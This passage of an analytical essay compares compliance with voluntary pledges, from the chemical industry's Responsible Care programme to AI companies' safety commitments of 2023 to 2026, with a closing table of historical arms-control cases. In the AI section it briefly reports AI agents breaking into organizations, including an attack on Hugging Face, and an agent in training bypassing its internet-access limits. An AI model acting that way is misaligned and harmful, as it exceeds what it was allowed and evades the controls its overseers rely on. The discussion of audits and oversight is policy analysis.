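The association did apply some pressure. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that from 1996 the association gave the names of lagging companies to a committee of its board, whose members and staff urged those companies to do more. According to MIT News' *Paper focuses on chemicals' image*, the association's Richard Doyle told an MIT forum in 1998 that it had identified 32 struggling companies the year before. A few had left, but others had made "monumental changes".

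### Did members pollute less?

American plants that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals must report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. Outsiders could therefore use these reports to test Responsible Care, although the companies produced the figures themselves.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used these reports to study 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The participants were large companies and owned roughly a third of the facilities.

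A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They based the weights on the smallest spill that requires an emergency report, which is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for the mildest, so a pound of the most toxic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They then compared each facility's emissions with their estimate of what a facility of its size and type would normally emit. By this measure, a company improved if its facilities became cleaner relative to similar ones.

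Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly. After 1990 the rest of the industry improved faster than it had before, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have done most to improve companies that had not joined, by drawing public attention to them.

Members may differ from other companies in ways the data do not capture, so King and Lenox also ran a test that compares each company with itself over time. In that test, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But the test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox sensibly conclude that the evidence against any benefit is stronger than the evidence that membership made companies worse.

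Because companies choose whether to join the programme, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* tries to separate the effect of membership from differences between the companies that join and those that don't. It uses influences on the decision to join that should not affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for Dow. Dow's plant in Louisiana is then more likely to be in the programme, but the pressure in New Jersey does not itself clean up Louisiana. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant more cheaply, though the two economists ran statistical checks for such problems.

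The final version of their study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel nearly four years of reductions. An earlier draft found no average effect on pollution relative to plant size, and only some of its analyses showed increases, of 7% to 9%. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

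The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The estimates differ widely, but both suggest that the programme reduced accidents.

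Self-interest may explain the difference. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm people outside the plant. A company therefore has its own reasons to follow advice on preventing explosions.

### Adverse selection and free riding

Adverse selection happens when a programme attracts the companies that most need its good name. Clean companies gain little from the programme's badge because they can point to their own records. Outsiders cannot easily tell which members deserve the badge, so dirty companies gain more from it. If joining requires little real improvement, poor performers have the most reason to join, and their presence makes the badge less informative.

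King and Lenox's finding that members were dirtier fits this account, but it doesn't prove that companies joined to hide poor records. The association enrolled its existing members automatically, and companies that joined after 1990 were not noticeably different from earlier members. Members may also have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully.

Free riding means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. Suppose a cleaner plant costs its owner 10 and improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 50 to all companies together. A company gains in proportion to its share of the industry, s, so it will pay for the improvement only if

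s × 50 > 10.

A company with 1% of the industry would gain 0.5 and spend 10, so it does better to sign the principles and let others clean up. Only a company with more than a fifth of the industry would act for reputation alone. This helps explain why large, well-known companies such as DuPont supported the programme while smaller members had less reason to follow through.

The programme did seem to protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after it began, an accident at one company did less harm to other companies. This protection benefited members, but it also gave them less reason to improve.

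### Outside certification and the industry's reply

The association accepted some of the criticism. Terry Yosie, its vice president for Responsible Care, told the Duke Chronicle that it was taking the research seriously and had replaced the old codes with a modern management system (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). He also said that a UN summit had recognized the programme as a leading initiative, but this recognition is not evidence about emissions.

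The association's 2002 reforms made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005. Phillips writes that performance had levelled off in some areas and that people outside the industry were calling for independent oversight. The law had also come to require most of what the programme covered, and the share that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% in 2002. Some members objected that auditors would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork, and that nobody had shown that management systems improved results.

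The evidence so far supports their second objection. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other plants before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. Both studies could have missed small improvements, and they cover only the first years of certification.

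The most likely reason is that the auditors certified that a company had a management system, not that it had reached a particular level of emissions. Verification can't add much to a promise when the company chooses its own target. Nash had described the same weakness in the voluntary checks of the 1990s, in which reviewers confirmed that a company had a plan for transport accidents but did not evaluate whether the plan worked.

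The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, points to its members' more recent record. Its *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports that the rate of injuries and illnesses among members' employees has fallen by more than 26% since 2017, and claims that members are three times safer than the chemical industry as a whole. Its *Responsible Care® Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports that the most serious class of accidental releases fell by 24%. The environmental results are more mixed. According to its *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), emissions relative to output fell by 39% for sulphur oxides, 15% for nitrogen oxides and only 6% for hazardous air pollutants.

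These improvements may be real, but the association has not shown that the programme caused them. It compares members with non-members without adjusting for size or type of plant, an adjustment King and Lenox made.

### Who paid whom

The NIH funded the biologists, so it could threaten to withdraw their grants. The chemical industry's association instead collected dues from its members, and a company that disliked its demands could leave and still benefit from much of its lobbying in Washington. An association in that position will usually try to persuade members rather than expel them.

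Sanctions cannot explain the whole difference, because the 1974 pause held before the NIH had attached any rules to its grants. The biologists' promise was also easier to keep, because they had to avoid two well-defined types of experiment for a few months, in a field small enough for the leading researchers to know one another. Chemical companies had to spend money for decades towards goals they set themselves, while competing with companies that had made no such commitment.

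The American nuclear power industry is a closer comparison, because it also consists of companies. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged that its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute sent inspectors to members' plants and could turn to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission if a company resisted. It twice gave the commission its own critical assessments, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the commission's backing was probably not the only reason for the institute's success.

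## Safety pledges by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

AI companies began making safety pledges in 2023, when no funder could withdraw their grants and no regulator could order a shutdown. They have since promised to test their models, protect them from theft, report on their dangers and stop work that becomes too risky. Outsiders could usually check whether a company had published a document, but seldom whether it had done what the document described. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators deeper access, which may let them check more of what the companies do.

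### The main pledges

| Pledge | What an outsider can check | What an outsider cannot check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Reports on what models can do, rewards for finding flaws, labels on AI-generated images | How well a company protects its models from theft, what it tells the government |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Whether a company published a safety framework on time | Whether a model has crossed one of the framework's danger thresholds |
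| Companies' own frameworks | Changes to the text | Unpublished test results and the decisions based on them |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Whether a company announces an auditor | Whether its controls work, what the auditor tells its board |

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accepted the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models before release (red-teaming) and to protect unreleased model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model.

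The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any then released (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). A company whose next model only matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, could say that the pledge did not apply. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own most advanced one.

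At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed a second set of commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to define the level at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below that level.

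It was easy to check whether companies met the deadline. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in time but missed its own three-month deadline for the final version. The promise not to build an intolerably risky model is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean.

Even when the facts are public, people can dispute what a promise covered, as they did over India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion. In March 2025 Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public and published the safety documentation about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments.

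The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a series of break-ins by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In the worst of them, in July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page Accord with President Trump on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four layers of control they promised:

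- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the auditors' reports.

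*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord imposes no new regulatory requirements. The Accord also has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign the Accord.

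The promise of an outside audit improves on the earlier pledges. But the auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as intended, not whether the model is safe enough to release. Auditors of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similarly narrow task. The four layers do not require anyone to publish the findings, and each company picks its own auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece on what its headline calls a "giant loophole" in the deal, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is fair.

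### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues searched material that 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that the companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

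OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The average is given as 54% in the published paper's abstract, 53.3% in its results section and 52% in the journal's summary.

On protecting model weights the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The results section also gives 22.9% for this commitment. That is too high to fit its own statement that 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.)

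A company with a low score may have kept its commitments without disclosing that it did. The study counted only what companies had disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments required them to disclose anything. Companies also have good reason not to describe in detail how they protect their model weights, since this would help thieves. Some of the companies that scored zero develop few models of their own, so the commitment hardly applied to them. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the others could have disclosed more.

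High scores need the same caution. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92.2%, partly because companies that make no such models got full marks automatically. Companies also earned points for helpful steps without losing any for contrary ones. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

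The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. In Responsible Care, by contrast, members had worse records than outsiders. The forum members' higher average is weak evidence that joining helped, because they include the leading developers, whose work the commitments describe best.

The study also has no figures from before the pledge, so its scores cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. For example, every company published information about its models' capabilities, but companies were already doing this before July 2023, and it is also good advertising.

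### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Computing power is the scarcest resource in an AI company, so this looked like a large commitment.

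The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to the promised 20% of compute and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. One of these people said nobody had explained how to calculate the share. The pledge could have meant 5% in each of the four years, or very little until the last year.

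OpenAI answered that summer in a letter to US senators, saying that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company, not one team. This is a strained reading, because the announcement was about controlling superhuman AI. Company-wide safety work includes tasks such as keeping a chatbot from giving harmful answers, which OpenAI would have had to do anyway to sell its products.

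The phrase "secured to date" also makes OpenAI's promise smaller than it sounds. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, put its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity. OpenAI's 2024 letter omitted the phrase and referred to 20% of its computing resources, which would be a much larger promise. The company has not published figures that would let anyone check whether it kept either version.

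OpenAI may still meet the wording of its pledge, since the four years end in July 2027. But if Fortune's sources are right, the team that the pledge was meant to support never got what it needed. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only from insiders, as they had with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that promise in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new terms, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

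Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would continue and set the pace. In 2023 it had hoped its example would lead other companies and governments to adopt similar rules, but governments had done less than it expected.

Anthropic abandoned the pledge openly. Anyone could compare the two texts, and the company is not known to have broken the old pledge while it was in force. Its argument also has some merit, since a pause by one of several close rivals would delay the technology very little, and the company that paused might lose its customers and staff. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 as well. A pledge that lapses when competitors are close applies mainly when a pause would do the company little harm, and Anthropic's argument would excuse a company from almost any burdensome restraint it had promised to exercise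 alone.

The new condition resembles the one in the nuclear powers' promises not to test as long as the others refrained. Governments could usually detect a rival's test, but outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether Anthropic has a "significant lead", and Anthropic can only estimate what its rivals have not released.

The rewritten policy does increase public disclosure by committing Anthropic to publish reports on the risks of its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports.

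### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work anyway. OpenAI said on 18 August that, after the attack on Hugging Face, it had halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After Anthropic's models broke into three organizations during badly configured tests, the company stopped outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

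OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent in training bypassed the limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

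The companies appear to have kept to the August pauses, but they announced them largely after the fact, so they had little opportunity to break them. The September pause had no fixed end, and OpenAI alone decides when its condition for resuming is met. Customers could see that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model, but not whether the company had stopped training.

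The pauses also served the companies' own interests, because a developer whose agents attack strangers faces lawsuits, investigations and perhaps another attack. Similarly, when the United States and the Soviet Union withdrew tactical nuclear weapons in 1991, both governments feared losing control of them. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop training a profitable model whose dangers the public had not yet noticed.

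### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such evaluators could watch models during training, question staff and verify that a company was keeping its safety commitments.

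Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. That is enough to hire serious evaluators, but it also gives Accenture a strong interest in good relations with the company it evaluates. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

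Publication soon became the main point of dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. One of them said that Anthropic's position in some of the talks seemed to have shifted by 8 October.

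Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that returning evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it removed only confidential information and did not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

The companies have good reason to worry that an evaluator with an employee's access could carry trade secrets to a rival. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in arms control. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company treats as a trade secret may be just what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A company with the right to remove confidential material could therefore remove the most important findings.

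On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as an evaluator, and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. The company thus began to carry out its promise within five weeks. A better test will be whether METR can publish findings that embarrass Anthropic.

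On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If OpenAI goes no further, it will have quietly dropped that pledge and kept only the weaker one in the Accord. But OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it is too early to call this a breach.

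Apollo Research had set out its conditions before OpenAI chose it. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Influence is probably the hardest of these three conditions to write into a contract.

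### The Accord's first deadlines

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and it adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

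One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, said on 12 October that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies" to report that they had done their work. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes his suggestion that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance and take enforcement action. If adopted, this arrangement would make the Accord close to a verified commitment.

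The government and the companies set the first deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

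Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they do not require a company to publish an auditor's name, contract or findings, and the White House announced no penalty for missing them. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators and had linked them to the Accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, do not appear to have named any by 4 December.

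The Accord also commits its signatories to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Competition law also made the American chemical association reluctant to punish its members.

### Pledges as a first draft of law

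Defenders of voluntary pledges argue that companies can use them to try out rules before anyone knows enough to legislate, and that legislators can then adopt the rules that work. The 2023 commitments fit this idea, since the companies intended them to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented them alongside plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation.

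Several later laws turned parts of the pledges into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois requires safety audits and that California passed laws in the autumn of 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors. Legislatures might have passed these laws without the pledges, but the idea of a published safety framework appeared first in company policies and the Seoul commitments.

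California's law also shows that enforcement changes little if a company still writes its own rules. The state can punish a developer for ignoring its own framework, but the developer decides much of what that framework requires. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company can use this arrangement to limit its enforceable document to modest promises while keeping more ambitious ones in a policy it can rewrite.

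Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself, which no American pledge allows. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin fining these developers. A code of practice describes how companies can comply, but Meta refused to sign it.

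California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while the EU's is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million. If that company had a 25% chance of being caught and fined the maximum for a single violation, its expected loss would be $250,000 in California and $150 million in the EU. Only the EU figure is large enough to influence a frontier developer's decision to release a model early.

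The defence is much weaker at the federal level. More than three years after the first White House commitments, Congress has passed no comparable law. It is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the Accord's principles, but Trump opposes new legislation, and the Accord says only that codifying its terms over time may make sense. Duball calls the Accord a stopgap, which is probably right, but a stopgap can also give legislators a reason to wait. On this record, pledges have given ideas to governments that already wanted to regulate, but there is little sign that they have persuaded a reluctant government to do so.

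### Broken promises as deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could in principle act against a company that makes a false safety promise, because existing law lets it act against deceptive business practices. It has long used that power against companies that broke promises about customers' privacy.

The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices, according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) by the law firm Baker Botts. The firm expects the agency to compel documents and testimony from executives. Investigators could then learn things that no outside study can, such as how much computing power a team received. But the investigation followed the break-ins by AI agents, and the FTC has not said that it concerns broken safety pledges.

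The FTC would struggle to bring a deception case over most of the pledges described here, because it has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. Few people subscribed to ChatGPT because of the share of computing power that OpenAI gave to alignment research. Vague wording is another obstacle, since it is hard to prove that a company failed to "empower" its safety team. The FTC would have a much stronger case against a company that falsely claimed to have tested a particular product for a particular danger.

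Penalties are also slow. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under its general powers, so it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012, without a fine, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An AI model may be several generations out of date by the time a case leads to a fine.

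Enforcement also depends on politics. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. He has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, though he and Trump both say they will strictly enforce existing law. Private plaintiffs have filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but they are suing under California's computer-fraud law and do not need to prove a broken promise.

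The threat of a deception case could deter companies from making false statements about specific tests, but it would do little to stop them from openly abandoning a pledge. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pledge to pause, so customers could hardly claim afterwards that the old promise had misled them. Stricter enforcement might also encourage companies to promise less, or to word their promises so vaguely that nobody could show a breach.

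## What separates the pledges that held from those that failed

AI companies have kept some pledges, rewritten others and left outsiders unable to judge the rest, much as governments did before them. The table compares the main cases. Its entries for gain and cost are judgements made in hindsight, because few of the people involved quantified either.

| Pledge | Gain from a breach | Cost of keeping it | Who could detect a breach | What followed a breach | Outcome | Time to exposure |
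| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European powers: no gas projectiles, 1899 | Possible end to trench deadlock | A weapon of unknown value | Victims | Gas in return | Broken in 1915, with a claim of literal compliance | Same day |
| Italy, Japan, Iraq: no gas, 1925 | Large against unprotected troops | A real advantage | Victims | Condemnation, no sanctions for the gas | Broken | During each war |
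| Main powers in Europe: no gas, 1939-45 | Small | Small | Victims | No major breach | Kept | No major breach known |
| United States: no biological weapons, 1969 | Small | Small | Reporters, Soviet intelligence | Senate inquiry | Kept, apart from the CIA's toxin | About 5 years |
| Soviet Union: no biological weapons, 1972 | A weapon its rivals had given up | An existing programme | Insiders | Private protests, later site visits | Covert violation | 14 years |
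| India: peaceful use of the CIRUS reactor, 1956 | Prestige, a step towards a bomb | Giving up both | Everyone, once India tested | Canada ended nuclear aid | Literal compliance at best | 2 hours |
| Three nuclear powers: no tests, 1958 | New weapons | Delay to new weapons | Instruments, except for small underground tests | The United States resumed testing | Open abandonment by the Soviet Union | Announced beforehand |
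| The same three: no tests in air, sea or space, 1963 | Small while underground tests continued | Small | Instruments | Protests over stray debris | Largely kept | Soon after each leak |
| Soviet Union: no tests, 1985 | New weapons | Delay while the United States tested | Instruments | No breach | Kept for 19 months, then ended openly | No breach known |
| United States and Soviet Union: fewer tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Small or negative at first | Negative, since it saved money | Other states for withdrawals, insiders for destruction | American complaints | Largely kept in the 1990s, doubtful since | Unresolved |
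| China: no commercial hacking, 2015 | Trade secrets | Giving them up | Victims, security firms | Criminal charges, tariffs | Probably a covert violation | 2 to 3 years |
| Biologists: two experiments deferred, 1974 | Early results | A few months' delay | Colleagues | No known breach | Apparently kept | No breach known |
| Chemical companies: Responsible Care, 1988 | Money saved on pollution | Continuing expense | Researchers with emissions reports | Persuasion, no expulsions | Members' pollution fell no faster than other firms' | About 12 years |
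| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power, 2023 | More chips for products | Fewer chips for products | Insiders | Press reports | Disputed | 10 months |
| Anthropic: a pause if safeguards lag, 2023 | Keeping pace with rivals | Falling behind them | Staff | No penalty | Open abandonment, 2026 | Same day |

### Detection and punishment

The risk of being seen is not enough to make parties keep their promises. Italy is the strongest counterexample, because it gassed Ethiopian troops and the outside world knew about it during the war. Germany at Ypres and India at Pokhran also acted where others were certain to notice.

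Detectability is a much better guide to how a pledge fails than to whether it fails. Where outsiders had trouble proving a breach, the Soviet Union cheated on biological weapons and China probably cheated on hacking, and both kept claiming to comply. Parties that expected others to notice usually withdrew openly, as the Soviet Union did over nuclear testing, or argued that the wording allowed what they had done, as Germany and India did. The earlier model predicts roughly this pattern when monitoring improves. An open failure does less damage in one respect, because others can respond. The United States resumed testing within two weeks of the Soviet Union, but it waited 14 years for a witness to the Soviet biological weapons programme.

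Punishment is little better as a general explanation. It is worst at explaining the biologists' pause, because nobody is known to have ignored the 1974 letter, even though doing so would have risked no grant and broken no law. But the table understates the effect of threats, because a threat that works is never carried out. Germany did not use gas against armies that could retaliate with it, and China became interested in a pledge on hacking when American sanctions were close. Penalties imposed after a breach have a poorer record, and none in the table clearly brought a violator back into compliance.

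### Self-interest

Self-interest fits more of the cases than any other single explanation. Pledges mostly held when the party had little use for what it promised to give up, and mostly failed when the party badly wanted it.

Explaining these outcomes by each state's interests risks circularity, because anyone who knows the outcome can find an interest that fits it. Evidence from before the pledge is more convincing. Nixon's science advisers had already judged biological weapons to be of little use, and the US Joint Staff had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet Central Committee, by contrast, approved its huge biological programme months before Soviet diplomats signed the treaty. Someone who had seen those documents could have predicted that the two American pledges would hold and the Soviet one would fail.

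Gorbachev's test moratorium is the hardest case to explain by self-interest, because he kept extending it although the United States never joined. He did have some reasons of his own. Bidgood and Revill cite the analyst Pavel Podvig's finding that the Soviet Union began only one new strategic missile programme in the 1980s. They also describe a Soviet paper, written for the 1986 Reykjavik summit, on how test limits could hold back American work on space weapons. But the limits could have done that only if the United States also stopped testing, and Reagan had decided by December 1985 to continue. Self-interest can explain the later extensions only if it includes a better reputation abroad, and a definition that broad could explain almost anything.

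### Wording and reciprocity

Precise wording makes a breach harder to deny, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to keep the pledge. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium is the worst fit for the idea that precise pledges hold, since everyone agreed that a large nuclear explosion was a test and the Soviet Union resumed testing anyway.

A pledge can also be precise about the wrong thing. The 1899 declaration banned projectiles that spread gas, and Germany released gas from cylinders at Ypres. Scharre and Lamberth advise that bans on new technologies should focus on what a weapon is intended to do, because technical details go out of date. Such a ban would have covered the cylinders. But three of the pledges in the table were defined by purpose, and they went badly. India pledged to use its plutonium for "peaceful purposes", the Biological Weapons Convention allows microbes for peaceful purposes,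 and the 2015 pledge covered only theft meant to help companies. In each case an observer could see the activity and still be unable to tell whether it was forbidden.

Drafters can sometimes ban an act that is both harmful and easy to recognize, so that the rule doesn't depend on the other side's intentions or on the design of a particular device. "No gas" and "no tests in the atmosphere" were rules of this kind.

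Reciprocity explains the Soviet biological weapons programme least well. American restraint did not bring Soviet restraint, and it may have made cheating more attractive. Reciprocity works when the other side can see a breach and answer it in kind. The main powers in Europe could do both during the Second World War, but Ethiopia, which could see that Italy was using gas, had none to use in return.

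The cases suggest that these explanations matter at different levels of temptation. Promises held without much monitoring when a breach offered almost nothing, as with American biological weapons. Visibility did not prevent a breach when a party wanted the banned capability badly enough. Visibility and the fear of a response probably made the most difference when the temptation was moderate, as with gas in Europe after 1939 and atmospheric testing after 1963.

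### The limits of fifteen cases

These cases are well known, usually because the pledge failed dramatically or succeeded unexpectedly, so they leave out promises that governments quietly kept or forgot. A fairer sample might start with the 128 agreements in the Uppsala database, but that count measured oversight, not compliance. The cases are also not independent. At least six of the fifteen rows cover promises by the United States, the Soviet Union or both, and the 1963 treaty grew out of the failure of the 1958 moratorium. With five explanations and only fifteen rows, several combinations of them would fit about equally well.

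A pledge that was broken without detection also counts as a success. This matters little for gas attacks or atmospheric tests, which are hard to hide, but more for the American renunciation of biological weapons, the biologists' pause and the destruction of tactical warheads in the 1990s. If each of these three pledges had an independent 20% chance of a serious undetected breach, the chance of at least one such breach would be 49%. Any such breach would make unverified pledges look more reliable than they are.

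### Promises to do what one wanted anyway

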